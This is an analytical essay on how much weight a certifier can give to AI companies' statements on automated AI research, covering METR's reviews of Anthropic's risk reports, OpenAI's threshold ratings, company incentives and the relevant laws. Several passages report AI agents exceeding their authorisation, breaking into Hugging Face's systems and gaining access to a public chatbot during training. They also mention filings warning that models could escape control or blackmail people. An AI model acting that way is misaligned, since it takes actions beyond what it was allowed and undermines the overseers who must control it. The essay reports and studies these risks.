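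A loop that can't sustain itself still adds to the gains a company gets from hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But their 9% is a rough figure based on the uplift engineers report. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the loop is weaker than estimated.

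Even a strong loop could run only for a while. If AI speeds up just one part of model training, the other parts eventually limit overall progress. Some parts also have a ceiling. For instance, code that uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think these spurts are likely. During one, a company could see its pace of progress double, reasonably expect the trend to continue, and declare its research threshold crossed shortly before progress slowed again.

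## How well supported are the formal findings?

Outsiders know most about the evidence for one of the earliest findings, Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold. METR reviewed that finding and agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic has since relied more on measurements of how fast its models improve. METR examined that evidence too, and by then it thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold.

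### A survey of 16 people

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It started from the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model that couldn't do that job couldn't automate AI research as a whole, and Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

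Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of the company's automated tests, so the tests could no longer do much to rule out that a threshold had been crossed. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would have appeared to agree that the model was below the threshold, though few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "less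 than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 respondents first chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so nobody would have corrected an answer of "unlikely" from someone who had misread the question.

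METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," and wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR objected that the report's statement was inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one had not said.

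The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey," and ASL-4 was the safety level then tied to the threshold. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in ASL-4." That line mentioned both outcomes, but the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so staff could see which answer Anthropic expected. METR considered the framing a minor problem.

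METR had a more basic doubt about surveys because programmers in its own trials had misjudged how much AI helped them. It was especially sceptical that staff could predict how much more a model they had barely used might do with better tools.

### What METR concluded

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

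Anthropic privately gave METR benchmark results, data on how staff used Opus 4.6 and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found these useful, but enough only when combined with outside evidence. That evidence came from METR's own tests of the model and from months of customer use without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science.

METR completed its review in late April, when it had more than two months of public use to draw on. Anthropic had no such record when it made its finding in February, so its grounds were weaker than METR's, though its conclusion was probably correct. Public use can't reveal anything about a model that a company keeps for its own staff, and such a model could speed up research without outsiders noticing.

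METR rated the reasoning behind each of Anthropic's main claims separately from whether it agreed with them:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't fully automate AI research and isn't very close | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risks from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
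| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could speed up progress dramatically without taking over all of the work. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still set the overall direction, AI research would not be fully automated, but it could become far faster. METR found a milder version of this when it studied Anthropic in the autumn. People were in charge, and progress was about twice as fast as before.

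METR did this work under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review, but it made no redactions. Anthropic also let METR disclose the review while it was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

METR published two versions of its review in May. One covers the report as METR received it, and the other accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The second drops the objection to the sentence about "none of the participants" from the main list and explains it in an appendix. METR (2026) recommends the original, which is the better guide to how well Anthropic had supported its finding at the time.

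### From opinions to measurements

In April, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold either, but said in the system card that it was less confident than it had been about earlier models. By then it was also using benchmark scores to check whether progress had accelerated. This was an improvement because Anthropic could now consider the possibility that METR said the February report had missed. Other analysts with the same scores can also repeat the calculation, as METR did in the autumn.

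The evidence on automation improved less. In July, Anthropic still relied mainly on its staff's experience to conclude that Opus 5 couldn't replace them. The February survey was badly designed, but METR could identify exactly what was wrong with it because it had the questions and the number of respondents. A general judgement based on daily use may well be more reliable than 16 answers to a flawed question, but it gives a reviewer much less to examine.

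Outside tests fill some of that gap. METR tested a version of Mythos Preview before its release. According to *METR*, an entry in an online digest, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement these insights.

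Mythos Preview also judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff had described similar weaknesses, so the test supports the company's finding that the model couldn't replace its researchers. But the test covered only one task, and somebody had already found the insights, whereas in most research nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find.

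### Who gets the credit for a speed-up?

Anthropic's April scores showed a speed-up at Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed it to human researchers. Its finding that the threshold had not been crossed depended on this attribution, because the threshold concerns acceleration plausibly caused by AI.

Attributions like this are hard to check, partly because AI can help a person have an idea sooner. For example, a researcher might notice an important pattern after running 50 experiments, which take four months instead of ten because Claude writes the code. She could truthfully tell an interviewer that the idea was hers and that Claude contributed nothing to it, even though AI brought the advance forward by six months.

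Interviews can also give AI too much credit. If the same researcher had been waiting for chips the whole time, Claude's faster coding wouldn't have brought the advance forward, however helpful it seemed. Judging AI's effect requires knowing when the advance would have happened without it, and nobody at the company observed that.

Anthropic can't easily publish the details either. To judge whether an advance depended on AI, an outsider would need to know what the advance was, and a competitor could use the same information to copy it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment of its pace. METR quotes the company as saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The reason is credible, but when a finding depends on whether an advance is attributed to AI, outsiders can't check that attribution.

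METR had much better access in the autumn. Zvi reports that this included records crediting progress to particular staff, data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, and about 15 interviews with key people. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR concluded that AI now probably accounts for most of the acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic was probably already working on Mythos Preview then, so the conclusion gives some support to its April explanation.

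METR also considered how long the speed-up had lasted. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't account for its persistence. A single breakthrough normally raises scores once. For example, if models usually gain 15 points a year and a breakthrough adds 8, they gain 23 points that year and 15 the next.

Anthropic's estimates kept rising. According to Zvi, they were at least 1.5x in the Opus 5.5 system card in September and about 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card in October, and METR reached 1.9x by including newer unreleased models. A one-off advance was a reasonable explanation in April but a much weaker one by October. However, the three estimates may not be strictly comparable, and several human breakthroughs in a row could have produced the same rise.

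### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the company's merged code and making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal blog, noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than in February.

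METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

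Brinsa also reports that METR calculated the speed-up itself from the private figures, and one leading indicator implied 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

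The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when the company itself thought it could plausibly be above. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. An estimate just below two in August, with better models already in training, would therefore have been a good reason to think that Anthropic had met the acceleration condition or soon would.

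METR's own estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold was crossed. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration as of October was closer to 1.3x or 3x, and it changed its view of what might slow progress down several times as more information came in. On this evidence, both "crossed" and "not crossed" were defensible findings in July and August, and Anthropic had no good basis for sounding sure of either.

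Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's report soon after it came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argued that Anthropic essentially conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

### The later reviews

METR published three more reviews of Anthropic's evidence in the autumn. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is fairly brief and covers a different part of the August report. The other two, published together on November 5, cover automated research.

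| Published (2026) | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Automated research, February report | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto | None |
| October 20 | Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Could redact or veto | None |
| November 5 | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Some |
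| November 5 | Pace of AI progress at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November reviews were much better informed than the May one, but the public can check less of the reasoning. In May, METR could publish the survey question's wording and explain what was wrong with it. The full report it submitted in November was about 100 pages long, but METR had to leave much of the most important material out of the public version. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's judgement.

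That judgement also has limits, because METR worked from records and interviews and, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could therefore examine Anthropic's scores for those models but couldn't test for itself how well they did research.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he said Anthropic's own forthcoming analysis would cover where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis could help if it includes the figures behind the finding, but it can't replace an outside check of them.

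Other developers have received less outside scrutiny. METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes tests of an OpenAI model and of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, but no review of an OpenAI finding on self-improvement. The faults in Anthropic's findings are well known partly because Anthropic let METR look for them. Without a comparable review, nobody can assume that OpenAI's findings are better supported.

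### Did Anthropic move the threshold?

Anthropic replaced its entry-level test two weeks after admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models would pass. It then narrowed the meaning of the new test in April and July. A critic could reasonably say that the company changed the threshold whenever its models got close.

In February, Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so in his view it depends on trust and is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also thought its commitments didn't reflect the risks of powerful AI as he understood them, especially the risks of automated research.

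Redwood Research raised a different problem. The old test asked whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, which is hard to judge but easy to understand. Under the new test, staff estimates are useful only after Anthropic converts them into a change in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic hasn't published the basis for that conversion.

Redwood Research guessed that a 5x gain in productivity would double progress, while Anthropic's figure was 40x. Redwood also cited a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which it understood would give about 8x. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have a third party review it, because the company seemed to be making decisions with a model much less cautious than the public ones.

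These differences are large enough to change a finding. If staff were right in the autumn that AI made them about 12 times as productive, then progress had more than doubled according to either Redwood or the AI Futures Project, but was still well short of doubling according to Anthropic's April figure. Staff estimates are probably too high, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the company shouldn't base a finding on a conversion that outsiders can't examine.

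Some independent experts, though, were no more worried than Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Zvi, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's April estimate of less than 2x was therefore consistent with informed opinion at the time. It may still have been wrong, but there was no consensus that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

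Anthropic's reasons for the changes are sensible. The old assessments had become too subjective, readers found the new wording ambiguous, and the company wanted the threshold to mark the point where AI progress starts to compound. A company that learns more about a risk should be able to correct a badly defined threshold.

Not all of the changes made the threshold harder to cross, either. The current version counts a dramatic acceleration even if people still direct the research, a possibility METR had criticized the February report for leaving out. Anthropic then declared this version met in November, though it could have revised it again. That is some evidence that it wasn't changing the threshold to avoid ever crossing it.

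A delay of a few months would still matter when models improve this quickly. The company made each change knowing roughly how its latest models would score, and it has never published a finding on Opus 5 or any later model under the old entry-level test. Judging each new model against both the old and new wording for a year or so would take little extra work, and would show whether a change in the finding came from the model or the definition.

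## What pushes companies to overstate one and understate the other?

Reporting that AI writes a high share of its code helps an AI company sell its tools, while finding that it has crossed a research threshold can oblige it to spend more on security or to slow down. A company therefore has a reason to count AI-written code generously and to be reluctant to declare a threshold crossed. These incentives can't fully explain what companies report, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI each declared a research threshold met in November 2026, a week apart.

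### What a high code share earns

The companies that publish these figures also sell coding tools. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI since December 2025 thanks to the success of Claude Code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). OpenAI has shut down or delayed several other projects and focused on its own coding agent, Codex. When Anthropic reports that Claude writes nearly all of its code, potential customers learn that expert programmers rely on the product every day. AI News Today, cited by Infobae, pointed out that the 90% figure in Anthropic's prospectus also serves as an advertisement for Claude Code.

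The prospectus also addressed investors, who bought $81.3 billion of shares in the offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Business Standard reports that Anthropic wrote that its headcount had grown a little over fivefold since the end of 2024 while quarterly revenue had grown 86-fold, and that it partly credited Claude's work inside the company. The share of code Claude writes makes this explanation more believable but doesn't prove it, because revenue would have soared with demand for Claude even if people had written all the code.

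The effect on recruits is harder to guess. The Los Angeles Times reports that top researchers ask for multimillion-dollar offers. Some of them may prefer a company where AI does the tedious work, while others may wonder how long the company will need them.

Companies also run little risk of being caught if they exaggerate how much of their code AI writes. Outsiders can't see the records, and a company can often get a higher number honestly by changing what it counts.

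### What a crossing costs

Anthropic's threshold comes with security and reporting plans and, in some circumstances, a commitment to delay development. Delay would be expensive. The company told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier," according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

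Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, Anthropic could survive a delay of several months, but it would still be paying for chips while competitors released better models.

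Anthropic relies heavily on staff judgement for its findings, and staff had money at stake too. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Any who expected the share price to fall if Anthropic declared a threshold crossed had a reason to want that declaration delayed.

It isn't clear that investors saw crossing a threshold as bad news, though. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold on November 10, the same day it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. It sold the shares for $83 eight days later, and they opened at $111.50. The announcement didn't scare buyers away, but many things affect a share price, so this doesn't show that it helped.

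Investors may even have welcomed a declaration that a research threshold had been crossed, though it could also alarm regulators. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who accepts that plan would see a crossed threshold as a sign that it is working.

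### OpenAI's admission about hacking

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, even though the rating meant that the model needed stronger safeguards. This is the clearest case of a company declaring a threshold crossed despite the added burden. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

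In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might be Critical. A company that cared only about speed would have waited for better evidence before slowing its work.

However, this crossing would have been hard to deny. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that underscored the growing risks. Hacking ability is also much easier to demonstrate than a doubling in the pace of research, because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

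The rating didn't keep Astra off the market for long either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, two days after the designation. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems is also attractive to anyone with systems to protect.

OpenAI's larger sacrifices that autumn had other causes. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost," according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the news site TechCrunch connects the pause with a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also scrapped the GPT-6.1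 Astra update because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation.

These decisions suggest that OpenAI sometimes gives up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence of whether it judges thresholds fairly, because neither decision depended on a threshold.

### OpenAI's research rating

On November 17, OpenAI also declared that one of its models had crossed an AI research threshold. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra met its High threshold for self-improvement, the lower of its two levels. Sol did not, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. Zvi, who often criticizes the company, praised it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* for admitting that Astra met the threshold instead of dodging the issue.

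OpenAI called Astra the first model it had *released* at this level, which leaves open whether an earlier model that only its staff used had already reached it.

The admission probably had few downsides for OpenAI. A High rating requires stronger security controls, but GPT-6.2 Astra already needed strong controls because it was also rated Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI released the model the same day, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as a tool for customers' "hardest projects." Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time.

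A company has the strongest incentive to understate when crossing a threshold would require it to do something it isn't already doing. At OpenAI, this applies to the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because crossing it would require halting development. OpenAI has never declared that it crossed this threshold, and there is no good evidence that it should have.

### Why caution came sooner for biology

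Developers have been more willing to assume that a model might be dangerous when the risk is biological weapons than when it is research automation. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High for biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. For most of 2026, Anthropic didn't apply this caution to research automation.

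There are respectable reasons for treating biology and AI research differently. The danger from biology is specific, and a single release could be enough to cause it. The safeguards are also specific, since a filter can block questions about making a pathogen more infectious without affecting almost any other customer. Faster AI research is dangerous mainly because of what it leads to, and nobody has an equivalent filter for it.

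Safeguards on biology and on automated research also affect different people. Biology filters inconvenience some customers, most of whom have other work for the model. Safeguards against automated research would restrict the company's own staff in the use they value most. Business Standard reports that in April 2026 the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, overtook the company's monthly employee costs, excluding share-based pay. Even a modest restriction on that work would be costly.

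Both explanations predict that a company will be cautious where caution is easy, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One possible test is whether a company takes the easiest precautions first. Anthropic took one in February with its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and its November declaration about expected models was also precautionary. The difference in how the two claims were treated was temporary.

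### A warning or an advertisement?

Anthropic published its best-known acceleration figures in the June essay, which also argued that the world should have a way to slow or pause frontier AI development. The company had confidentially submitted its draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on June 1, three days earlier.

*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the timing of the warning made some observers suspect Anthropic was trying to generate hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda," meaning that it used safety rules to hold back its rivals, an accusation Anthropic rejects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that the company was selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning that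 the world might need an emergency brake.

Jack Clark, one of the essay's two authors, described it as a warning. He said Anthropic wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The essay partly supports his description, since an advertisement would probably have left out the admission that the eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity.

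The call for a pause is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it committed Anthropic to nothing unless several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan also points out that in February the company had dropped a stricter pledge never to train a model without a guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors pressed ahead. He may well be right, but support for a joint pause is then little evidence of Anthropic's willingness to stop.

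Anthropic's later actions are more informative, but the evidence is mixed. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay calling for slower progress. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when a new model arrives every month or two.

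The June figures were probably both a sincere warning and good publicity. The pressure to overstate is unusually strong because a large acceleration helps both to sell AI and to argue for regulating it. In most industries, claiming that a product works very well doesn't help the people warning about it.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment and said that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, so outside shareholders can't force them to speed up, which gives him some room to keep that promise. But the founders also own shares, and Anthropic still needs money for chips.

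### Automated research in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's offering documents describe research automation as both an advantage and a danger. The company calls the process in which each Claude model helps build the next "closing the loop." It told investors that its use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening its lead, Business Standard reports. According to Infobae, Anthropic considers the loop one of the biggest structural advantages in the industry.

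In the risk section of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that models could pass on flaws to their successors, and that these flaws would be hard to detect or fix (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also wrote that near-future models could substantially automate AI development (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*), and that progress might then go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

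A prospectus gives a company a reason to declare that it has crossed a threshold. Companies usually want to disclose more risks there, because an investor who was clearly warned will find it harder to sue if the risk comes true. On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, and Anthropic declared the threshold crossed five days later. If the final prospectus had still described the threshold as something the company might meet, a buyer who lost money could have argued that the prospectus was out of date. Anthropic may simply have reached its conclusion that week, but its lawyers would have had good reason to prefer disclosure.

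### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statement about their compliance. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances."

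The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
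- escape from the control of the developer or user.

A claim that AI writes 80% of a company's code isn't about any of these, so SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover it. The law probably does cover a statement that the catastrophic risk from automated research is low. It's less clear whether it covers a finding only that a model hasn't doubled the pace of progress, since faster research isn't on the list.

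The good-faith exception would protect most honest mistakes. For example, if a court found it misleading for Anthropic to write in August that the speed-up was below twofold, the company could reply that this was literally true and that its experts believed it. The exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable.

SB 53's ban on misstating compliance may not cover Anthropic's research threshold. In December 2025, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A false claim to have followed the voluntary policy might therefore break the law only if the claim was also about catastrophic risk.

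The duty to follow a published framework can discourage a company from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model rated High for hacking without all the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed this. If OpenAI had given the model a lower rating, the group could not have cited that requirement.

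The penalty is unlikely to change a large company's mind. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Bad publicity and political trouble would probably hurt it more.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it doesn't apply to statements companies made in 2026. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

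### Securities law

US securities law can apply to both kinds of statement if they would matter to a reasonable investor. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits making untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares, or leaving out facts needed to keep other statements from being misleading. The rule covers both private and listed companies, and it applies to blog posts as well as filings. Investors who sue must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

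Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter but applies only to the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. If that filing includes a materially false or misleading statement, buyers can sue the company without proving intent. Anthropic therefore took a greater legal risk with the 90% figure in its prospectus than with the 80% figure in its essay.

Courts allow vague optimism, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on it. OpenAI's statement that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" would probably qualify, as would Amodei's promise not to bend to pressure. A percentage for a particular month is different because someone can check it against records. But Anthropic didn't define the "contributions" it counted, which makes its figure hard to prove false.

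A formal finding is usually an opinion, such as Anthropic's statement that it does not think a model meets the threshold. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for that opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. For example, if a company wrote that it believes it is below a twofold speed-up but didn't mention that its central estimate is 1.97, a court could find the statement misleading if the omitted estimate mattered to investors.

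The law gives special protection to forecasts in many company statements, but Congress excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings. Courts may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings, which is one reason a prospectus contains so many warnings.

| Rule | AI-written code share | Finding on a research threshold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Almost certainly not covered | Covered if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the legally required framework | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
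| RAISE Act (New York) | Probably not covered | Probably similar to California | Not in force until January 1, 2027 |
| Rule 10b-5 | Covered if material to investors | Covered if material to investors | Investors must prove knowledge or recklessness |
| Section 11 | Covered only in the registration statement | Covered only in the registration statement | Opinions are harder to challenge than facts |

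Regulators have acted against exaggerated claims about AI, but mostly those made by small companies, and in much clearer cases than claims about AI-written code. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how much human help its drive-through ordering system needed, but did not fine the company.

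The closest parallel to a company's claim about how much of its code AI writes is the case of the shopping app Nate. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas did it by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. A company that says AI writes 90% of its code, when a stricter count would give 80%, exaggerates far less than Nate's founder allegedly did.

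No regulator appears to have penalised a large AI developer for a claim about how much of its code AI writes or for a finding on a research threshold. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The suit concerns what the companies built rather than what they said about it, but if it reaches the exchange of evidence, the groups could ask for the internal estimates behind the public findings.

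## How much weight should a certifier give to each?

A certifier should give much more weight to a company's admission that it has crossed a research threshold than to a denial. A claim that AI writes most of the company's code is very weak evidence of a crossing, though it can be a good reason to ask for records. Each statement's weight depends on how much a crossing would change the company's likelihood of making it.

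### Three positions

The case for relying on the formal finding is that only it is about the threshold. The people who make the finding have also seen unreleased models and internal data, which a certifier reading press reports has not. And companies do sometimes declare that a threshold has been crossed, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in November 2026.

But the company making the finding has an interest in the result, and it may be late to report that a threshold has been crossed. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months before the company declared it met.

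That delay is the best argument for treating public claims as an early warning. Anthropic published its figures on code and productivity in June, and Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting. A certifier who waited for the formal declaration would have been among the last to react. Acting on a false alarm does little harm if the certifier only asks questions.

If a certifier treats a high share of AI-written code as a warning sign, that sign will almost always be present. Cherny said in January that Claude wrote all of his code. A few weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR agreed was not close to fully automating AI research. Once the share reaches 100%, it also can't rise when something important changes.

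The last option is for a certifier to rely on neither statement and measure the pace of progress directly. This is attractive because nobody could have worked out the estimate in METR's autumn study from the code share or the finding on Opus 5. According to Bot Mutiny, the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, so the amount of work is not the main obstacle.

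Access is a bigger problem, because METR needed Anthropic's permission. The threshold may also be too vague to test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls OpenAI's Critical level "hardly falsifiable." It argues that a fivefold speed-up lasting several months might fall within the error of existing measurements, and that OpenAI names no benchmark for a "superhuman research-scientist agent." It mainly recommends independent evaluation, but an evaluator would still need to know what to test for.

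Direct measurement is the best of the three when a certifier can get it, but most certifiers will start with only the published statements and will need a way to weigh them.

### When a statement is evidence

A statement is evidence of a crossing only if the company would be more likely to make it after crossing than before. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

**odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the statement if crossed ÷ chance of the statement if not crossed)**

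The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the statement should change nothing, however impressive it sounds.

Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has crossed its threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. The rates in this table are invented:

| What the company says | How often, if crossed | How often, if not crossed | Likelihood ratio | Certifier's estimate afterwards |
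|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI writes most of our code" | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
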